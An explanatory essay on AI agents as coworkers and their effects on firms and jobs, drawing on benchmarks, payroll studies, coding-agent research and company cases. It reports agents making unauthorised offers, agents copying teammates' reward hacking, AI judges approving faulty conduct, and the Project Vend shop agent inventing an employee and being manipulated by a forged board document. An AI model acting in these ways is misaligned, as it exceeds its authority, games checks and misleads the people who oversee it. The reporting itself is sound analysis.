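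*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks designed so that the technical work is easy and dealing with other people is hard. In one of the 100 tasks, the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule and inform everyone affected. It must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra did the task three times. It got everything right once, and twice it offered the advertiser airtime without approval. In one of those cases it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

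Astra was the best of the eleven models, with a success rate of 68.2% on a single attempt. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84% of the tasks, but all three times on only 50%. Ordinary work should be easier than these tasks, because Barres and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development.

On average, the models met 92.8% of the technical requirements and 61.3% of those that called for discretion or fairness towards colleagues. A common mistake was to give away a secret while refusing to reveal it. When given more time to reason, models failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. Models with greater general ability did better at nearly everything else, but ability was a poor predictor of whether a model would keep a confidence. The next generation of models may therefore be much better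 at the work without being much more discreet.

Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do some of the same workdays. Most had an AI assistant, and those working alone met only 39.6% of the requirements. The average agent did far better than the professionals on technical work and about as well on discretion. However, the professionals were new to the company, and its clock ran eight times faster than real time, so the comparison is weak evidence about how agents compare with staff who know their firm. It does show that discretion is hard for people too when they are rushed and new to a workplace.

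### Good talkers with bad habits

New employees pick up a group's habits by watching others, and AI agents do too, at least with cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it. The habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

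Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Many copied it even when they could see that it had failed, so success alone doesn't explain the copying. They seem to have treated the teammate's behaviour as a sign of what was normal there. In principle, the same tendency could help an agent learn a firm's good habits without anyone writing them down, but Vaid's experiments don't test this. They do suggest that a firm with hundreds of agents can't treat one agent's misconduct as an isolated fault.

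None of this is due to a lack of verbal skill. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone takes a good argument and a sense of what will move them. A good colleague also has to ask questions that make them look ignorant, warn a manager who doesn't want to hear it, and report that they have broken something. The study didn't measure any of this. If an agent says that unfinished work is finished, its persuasiveness makes people more likely to believe it.

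### Do agents need to cooperate as people do?

A firm might avoid many of these problems by not asking agents to behave like colleagues. In CooperBench, one agent doing both jobs did better than two agents talking to each other, so using one agent is often the obvious remedy. Larger jobs need many agents, but software can do much of the coordinating, as it did in the Bun port. The copies of Claude there did not need to trust or encourage one another, and they could criticise one another's code without causing offence.

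This reply is strong where people have already decided what they want and a machine can check the result. Some developers nevertheless organise agents like human colleagues. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes simulated employees that share no internal state and coordinate only by email and Teams, Microsoft's chat program. When an email fails to arrive, they try another channel. In *MiniCorp* (2026), agents running GPT-5.6 Sol exchange messages and send their proposals to a chief executive, and approved decisions take effect the following week. Such arrangements are slower than sharing files directly, but they leave a record that a person can follow and give someone the chance to stop a bad decision.

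The reply is weaker when the work involves people outside the team of agents. However the agents were arranged, they could not have known that Hartley's discount was a secret, because only the director knew that. The advertiser, who was also outside the team, took the unapproved offer as a promise. A firm could prevent that mistake by barring agents from emailing customers, but an employee would then have to do that part of the job.

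### Who answers for the work?

An employee who makes an unauthorised offer may be reprimanded or lose their job, and most employees are careful partly for that reason. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and its employer remains responsible to the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

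Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that as machines make work cheap to carry out, the ability to check it and the willingness to take responsibility for it will be scarce. In firms, people would decide what they want, machines would do it, and people would check the result and take responsibility for it. Catalini and colleagues warn against leaving the checking to AI, because models may share the same blind spots.

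CoworkerBench provides some evidence for this warning. Five models read records of the workdays without the list of requirements and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the days that the agents had failed. The five models read the records of the two days with the unapproved offer 30 times in total and approved of the agent's conduct every time. In 19 of those readings, they described the offer and said it was fine. Programmers are similarly debating whether a person still needs to inspect code, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over this work. But even if an agent found more faults than a person did, it would still be unclear who is responsible for the ones it missed.

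If firms do need an answerable person, they may not need many. A supervisor who could check one agent's workday in 15 minutes could cover 32 agents in eight hours. At Fable 5.2's failure rate in ORGWorld, about ten of those 32 workdays would contain a mistake. But 15 minutes may be far too little to find one unapproved offer in a day's emails, especially for somebody who doesn't know who has to approve airtime. If a proper check took two hours, the supervisor could answer for only four agents.

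## What happens inside firms that hand work to AI?

Software firms that adopt coding agents produce much more code but only a little more finished software, and the largest study of these firms found no clear change in how many people they employ. AI has affected staffing more in customer service. Klarna and Salesforce say they need far fewer people to answer customers, but Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut jobs because of a new AI system and had to apologise for it within weeks.

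### Why faster tasks need not mean fewer workers

The speed-up formula from the discussion of the Bun port also applies to staffing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the work of producing software. If coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, work that took 100 hours takes 73, and output per hour rises by 37%. A firm could then produce as much software as before with 27% fewer engineers, but would need all of them if it wanted 37% more.

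The formula holds only if nothing else gets slower. Suppose engineers also spend 10% of their time reviewing one another's code, and code from agents takes twice as long to review. Work that took 100 hours then takes 83, and the gain falls to 20%. If agents make coding only twice as fast, the work takes 95 hours and the gain is 5%.

The formula also assumes that people can make good use of every hour they save. But if one senior engineer must approve every change and can approve only ten a week, the team can't finish more than ten a week. Approval is then the bottleneck task, and writing code faster only adds to the changes waiting for approval.

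Quality can hold up output in a similar way. The economist Michael Kremer described how in his O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simplified version, the value of a product made in *n* steps is

output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the value of a perfect product and each *q* is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. Ten steps at 0.95 give a product worth 60% of *B*. If a machine then does nine of them perfectly and the tenth at 0.5, the product is worth only 50% of *B*, less than before. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the idea to whole jobs. Nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

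Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers divide a fixed amount of time among their tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and output is proportional to the four qualities multiplied together. If a machine does one task as well as the worker did, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises to 2.4 times its previous level. The firm would gain even if the machine did its task only half as well. Extra time improves most real work much less than this, but the example shows why a firm might automate a task that its staff do better.

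It follows that nobody can judge the tasks in a job one at a time, because automating one changes what the firm gains from automating another. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may wait a long time and then automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise while their jobs are partly automated. In the ten-step example, a small improvement in the last step is worth 59% more when the other nine are perfect than when they are at 0.95. The worker loses this advantage if a machine learns to do the last step too. Exposure scores add up tasks as if they were independent, so they will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another.

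### How much faster are programmers?

To use the speed-up formula, a firm needs to know how much faster coding has become, and programmers are bad at estimating this. METR ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they used it, they mostly worked in a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

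The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Programmers use much better tools now, so this slowdown no longer applies, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to distrust figures that firms get by asking staff how much time AI saves.

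METR ran a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* against posts that presented the 18% as a finding, because METR itself called the data unreliable.

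Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for the study. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

Selection like this can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10% instead of 26%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but it can't tell by how much. It also had trouble measuring time when developers ran several agents at once or did something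 else while an agent worked.

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent early this year. They merged about 24% more pull requests (batches of code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review) and kept this up for four months. The study does not establish whether the extra pull requests made the software better.

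### What 655 firms got from coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), follows work from the first line of code to the finished product. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers track what their engineering teams do, and include code, task lists, calendars and the dates on which each firm adopted AI tools. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 445 million events and about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms up to August, according to the programmer Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

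Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted a tool early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose one firm started using agents in January 2025 and a similar one in January 2026. If code output rose 35% at the first firm during 2025 and 5% at the second, they would attribute the 30-point difference to agents. This works only if both firms would otherwise have grown at a similar rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, though a firm under pressure to cut costs might also rush these steps.

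The table shows the November results one year after adoption, from 山下 (2026), *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算*, an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. Assistants suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat. The figures for agents are gains on top of those from assistants.

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30.4% | +44.0% |
| Pull requests | +20.9% | +35.7% |
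| Completed tasks | −1.5% | +13.7% |
| Completed large features | +3.4% | +18.0% |

The number of completed tasks, meaning those whose code goes into use, rose by 13.7% with agents. That rise is only borderline statistically significant, and it is less than a third of the rise in lines of code.

The result changed between August and November. In August, Chen and Stratton reported that agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no significant rise in completed tasks. Their estimates then ruled out a rise in completed tasks of more than 12%, but the November estimate is above that limit. The newer data include five more months and better agents, though the set of firms also changed. The claim that agents produce more code but no more software comes from the August version of the paper.

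Most of the loss seems to happen in code review. Pull requests took 3.56 days on average to get approved before agents, and about two days longer a year after adoption. Reviewers started later, took longer once they started and left 38.6% more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, adds that reviewers had asked for changes to 13% of pull requests before agents and about 25% afterwards, although pull requests had not grown. That suggests the code needed more correction. But Chen and Stratton heard from one engineer whose firm had begun to require senior approval for AI-written code after it caused outages, so stricter rules may explain part of the rise.

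Chen and Stratton's model implies that firms responded by putting 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. They can't easily add reviewers from outside, because 82.8% of reviews came from somebody who had already worked on that code. This fits Naur's argument that a program depends on the people who understand it. About four in five firms had AI review tools, but these tools wrote only 23.3% of the comments. The reviewers seem to be catching the extra mistakes, since bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff points out that Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, which matter more than the number of bugs.

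Reviewers at other firms may be less careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output, which they did ten months later. After adjusting for month-to-month changes that affected everyone, the study links each developer's growing use of AI to about 1.5 times as many pull requests, a large gain for such studies. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company got through more code than the average firm in Chen and Stratton's data, possibly because it checked less of it.

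In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied programmers on GitHub rather than firms, and also found that gains shrink on the way to release. Pipeline Mag gives their estimates for the most independent agents as 240% more saved changes, 80% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, firms would shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5%, because they need both. In app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not. This casts doubt on the hope that cheaper software will create its own demand, although firms write most software for their own use and never put it in an app store.

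### Did those firms employ fewer people?

Neither version of Chen and Stratton's paper finds a significant effect on employment. The August estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, measured from LinkedIn, but for engineering jobs they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm with 100 engineers could therefore have lost 13 because of agents without contradicting the result.

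Chen and Stratton also simulated what happens once firms have had time to adjust their staff. In their simulation, output rises by 16.1% but engineering employment falls by 13.2%, because customers don't want enough extra software to keep all the engineers busy. A fall of that size is just within the range that the August data could not rule out, so the fact that no fall has been measured so far is not evidence against the simulated one.

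Their forecasts for 2031 depend almost entirely on review:

| | Software output | Engineering jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People review code at today's pace | +57.8% | −10.3% |
| Review speeds up as fast as coding | +341.4% | −76.2% |

In the second case, each remaining engineer produces about 18.5 times as much software as before. Demand would have to grow by the same factor to save every job, but in the model it grows 4.4 times. Slow review keeps most of the engineers employed in this model. The exact figures deserve little trust because nobody has observed how much software customers would buy at such a low price. The prediction that faster review would reduce employment is more believable, and developers are working hard on automatic review.

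Firms can also shrink without dismissing anybody. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Managers have reasons to play down layoffs to a supplier that will publish the results, but Danish payroll records show the same pattern. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) find that by late 2025, Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their earlier employment path than other firms. The gap came entirely from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. If software firms behave similarly, a study that ends about a year after they adopt agents will miss much of the effect.

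The companies Anthropic interviewed said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Reorganising takes longer than buying licences, which is another reason to expect larger effects on staffing later.

### Three companies that replaced support staff

Customer service workers look easier to replace. They do similar tasks in parallel, like the typists in the pool that Cappelli and colleagues described, so a firm that automates a third of the conversations can manage with roughly a third fewer people.

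Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and satisfied customers about as well as people did. It also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, which suggests that most customers weren't giving up. But 700 people would each have to handle more than 150 conversations per working day to match that total, so many of the conversations must have been very short. Outsourcing companies employed most of Klarna's support staff, so the first job losses were at those companies, as Cappelli and colleagues had predicted.

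In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. He said it would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, although many reports treated his comments as proof that the experiment had failed, and the new recruitment began with a tiny pilot. By November 2025 Klarna said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Its workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mainly because it didn't replace people who left. Klarna therefore went into 2026 with AI doing more of its customer service than when the assistant launched, and with people available for customers who wanted them.

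In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly considered the needs of the business, and let the 45 people keep their jobs.

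Even the bank's own figure didn't support the cut very well. A worker who takes 30 calls a day answers 150 a week, so 2,000 fewer calls a week would replace about 13 people. The voice system may have worked as intended, and managers misjudged how many staff they would still need. Despite the embarrassment, the bank announced about 300 more job cuts in February 2026.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made the largest cut of the three. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of them to other departments. The AI agents that took over customer support conversations run on Agentforce, which Salesforce sells to other firms, so Benioff had a commercial reason to make the number sound impressive.

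In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models. One problem was that models began to skip instructions when given more than about eight. Salesforce was adding fixed rules to Agentforce, so that ordinary software would carry out the steps that must always happen. This was a change to the product, though some websites reported it as regret over the 4,000 jobs. Salesforce did not say it was bringing those jobs back. In February 2026 Business Insider reported that the company had cut fewer than 1,000 further jobs, including some in the Agentforce team itself.

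Commonwealth Bank's reversal is a good example of AI failing to replace workers, though it concerns 45 people. Klarna's reversal is also often cited, but AI kept most of the work it had taken over there, as it did at Salesforce. Those two companies changed how customers reach a person or how much freedom the model has. All the figures on quality come from the companies, however, and a poor answer may not lead to a complaint that anyone records.

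### A shop run by Claude

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices, kept notes on its finances and talked to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

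Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests and refused to order anything dangerous, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave discount codes to people who asked nicely, and a general discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After somebody pointed out that this made no sense, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, but it resumed them within days. The shop started with $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

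It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and described a conversation with an invented Andon Labs employee. On April 1 it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius had better tools, including a customer database and stock records that showed what each item had cost. It had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Anthropic considered these procedures among the most useful changes, and loss-making weeks became rare.

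Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and decided whether to allow generous treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds and store credit went up, and Seymour approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also spent nights exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Seymour ran on the same kind of model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please. Catalini and colleagues warned of this problem when they advised against letting AI check AI.

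Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius was ready to lock in a price for onions months ahead, until someone mentioned that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It offered to pay a security guard $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who had their own version of the shop, persuaded Claudius to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5. When the chief executive agent tried to restore order, they produced a forged document saying that the board had suspended its powers, and the agents accepted it. That shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

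The journalists were trying to break it, which few customers of an ordinary shop would do. The models are also more than a year old, and current agents would very likely keep better accounts. A till that blocked sales below cost would have prevented many of the first shop's losses without requiring better judgement from the model. A rule for catching a forged letter from the board is harder to write, but a human manager would probably have phoned the owner to check.

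## Has employment fallen in the jobs that models do best?

Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI is still growing, though a little more slowly than in other occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused, because several other changes affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

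### How to estimate an effect of AI

To estimate what employment would have been without AI, economists look at workers whom AI should affect less. Suppose young people's employment falls 11% in occupations exposed to AI and rises 10% in less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations now have 89. They would have 110 if they had grown as fast as the others, so they are 19% short. Economists who attribute this shortfall to AI are assuming that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it.

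That assumption fails if something else hit the exposed occupations harder. Economists have suggested several such causes:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand.
- Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.
- A tax change in 2022 stopped American firms from deducting software development costs immediately.
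- Firms can send work that people do remotely to cheaper countries, and remote work may also make beginners less attractive to hire.
- The pandemic disrupted education, so recent graduates may be less well prepared.

Researchers try to rule out other explanations by narrowing the comparison. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation removes the effect of anything that affects the whole occupation equally. Comparing occupations inside one firm removes the effect of a firm-wide hiring freeze. Other researchers, including Chen and Stratton, compare firms that adopted AI at different times.

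Comparing occupations can also exaggerate the harm. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but five graduates take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The exposed occupations then employ 95 young people and the others 105. That is almost 10% fewer in the exposed occupations, although only five people changed their plans and all of them have jobs.

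### The payroll study

Much of the debate is about *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 25 million American workers. The study includes only full-time workers at firms with records for every month since January 2021. This left 3.5 to 5 million people a month, at least 250,000 of them aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey reaches about 50,000 workers of all ages, too few to follow young programmers reliably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by their β exposure score.

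The first version of the paper, published in August 2025, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. By November the reported figure was 16%. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision with data up to June, and the headline figure was 19%. This is not directly comparable with the earlier two figures because it does not adjust for firm-wide changes. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

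Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Employment fell among young workers because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs also fell, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those AI hardly affects. Layoff figures alone therefore don't show most of the change.

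How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of requests to Claude, which separate handing over a task from asking for help with it. Employment of young workers fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's share of handed-over tasks. The figure was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Occupations where people mostly asked for help showed no such decline.

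The split by age is especially clear among programmers. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, still showed large declines for this age group, modest declines for slightly older developers and growth for the rest. Customer service followed a similar pattern. Employment of home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, grew fastest among the youngest workers.

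### Could interest rates explain it?

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the decline started too early for AI to have caused it. For software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of it had happened by June 2023. Firms would have had to decide that a chatbot could replace junior staff, rebuild their procedures around it and change their hiring within about six months of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI didn't release the tool that let other companies build on ChatGPT until March 2023, or a version with security guarantees for businesses until that August. Job advertisements for the most exposed occupations had already peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise.

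They also point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if it applies equally to all ages. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, everyone gets a year older and there are no 22-year-olds left. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

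Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in people not blaming AI for lost jobs, but their argument is easy to check. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the payroll researchers accepted part of it. When they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. The later date also weakens the objection, because firms had far better tools by 2024.

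The payroll researchers do not think interest rates explain the rest. Occupations sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations was 18%. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

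The end of the pandemic boom is a better explanation for the early years of the decline than for the later ones. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had erased the earlier gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes the results little, so the tax change and the technology industry's overhiring can't be the main explanation.

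Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline, from 18% to 9%. If graduates' jobs suffered after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, 9% is the better estimate. But AI may affect these jobs because they use what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves a decline of 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

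ADP's clients may also be unusual. Large firms are overrepresented among them, and new companies are missing from the main sample. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but only about 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, whose margin of error includes no fall. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers' summary of their revision, adds that estimates adjusted for firms, as the 13% and 16% figures were, have become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis.

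AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in exposed jobs since about 2024. The part of the gap that AI caused is likely well below 19%, but nobody has measured it convincingly.

### Denmark and the whole American economy

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used detailed Danish records to compare workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the pair's 2025 paper found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, and no change in how many jobs the adopting workplaces created or cut. Early-career employment did fall in Denmark, but the comparison showed that AI was not the cause.

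This is better evidence about early adoption than any ranking of occupations, because it measures whether people actually used AI. But it may no longer describe Denmark. Bonin and colleagues found that by late 2025, small Danish firms that had adopted AI in 2023 were hiring less than others, and a study published in 2025 could have missed most of that.

The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for effects of AI on the whole American economy. Its first report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the occupations most at risk should have dropped. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that an update on October 14, 2026 still found no connection between AI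 use and employment or unemployment.

The Yale results rule out mass displacement, but they could easily miss the decline in the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so this group was roughly 4% of all workers. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be less than 1% higher. That difference would hardly show in national figures, even though the decline is serious for new graduates.

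### What the autumn's reports measured

Several reports since September have seemed to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), published by the Census Bureau in September, measured exposure by college subject rather than by job. It based each subject's exposure on the occupations its graduates had entered before the new models appeared, then followed later graduates' employment and earnings. The results therefore include computer science graduates who end up working in cafés, who would be missing from the programmers in the payroll study. Among graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them had gone into lower-paying industries.

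That is a large loss of income, and it helps explain why the payroll study found little change in pay. The study compared base salaries in the jobs young people had, so it would not count the income a graduate lost by never getting a programming job. Graduates also choose their subjects before they look for work, which removes one source of confusion. But demand for the most exposed subjects could have fallen for other reasons, and the payroll study notes that other research found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT.

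Later that month, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covered a report which concluded that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* had also concluded that AI exposure did not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree had risen slightly over three years but was still lower than in 2017.

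Both reports could be right about graduates in general even if the Census paper is right about exposed subjects. Suppose a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, and AI alone lowered their employment rate by five percentage points. The rate for all graduates would fall by only one point. Most graduates who couldn't find work would be out of work for other reasons, though AI could be a major cause for those who studied the exposed subjects.

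*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It estimates that real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most was 6.7% lower after 2023, and finds no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. A September article, *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026), appears to be about this study.

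Edlich and Slok's result needs confirmation. The estimated effect was 24.3% for service workers and not significant for top earners. This pattern would be odd if AI were the cause, since models have made the most progress in well-paid work such as programming. Other changes in low-paid work after the pandemic could have caused it. The payroll study gives their result some support, because people who stayed in exposed jobs got smaller raises than people who stayed in other jobs, but the differences were small.

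In early November, two short analyses led to reports that AI had begun to destroy jobs more widely, according to *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated that annual productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. A Goldman Sachs report that circulated on social media found that unemployment was rising with exposure to AI in industries outside technology, including finance and telecoms.

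Productivity is output divided by the labour used, so it can rise even when output doesn't. If output grows 3% a year, productivity grows 2.2% when hours worked rise by 0.8% and about 5% when hours fall by 2%. Wilkins reports the Financial Times' caveat that smaller staffs may explain much of the rise. AI could have allowed firms to employ fewer people, or firms could have been cutting staff they should not have hired in 2021.

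Iscenko and Curto Millet had identified Basmajian's three industries as especially sensitive to interest rates, and neither November analysis separates the effect of AI from the effect of rates. The figures are compatible with an AI effect that has begun to spread, and they justify watching these industries closely, but they are weaker evidence than the payroll study or the Census paper.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

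Some employers say that AI caused their layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, records the reasons employers give. AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors* reports that, in the firm's figures for the first nine months of 2025, employers attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI and 208,227, about twelve times as many, to economic conditions. These figures are more than a year old, and the reasons employers gave may not be their real ones.

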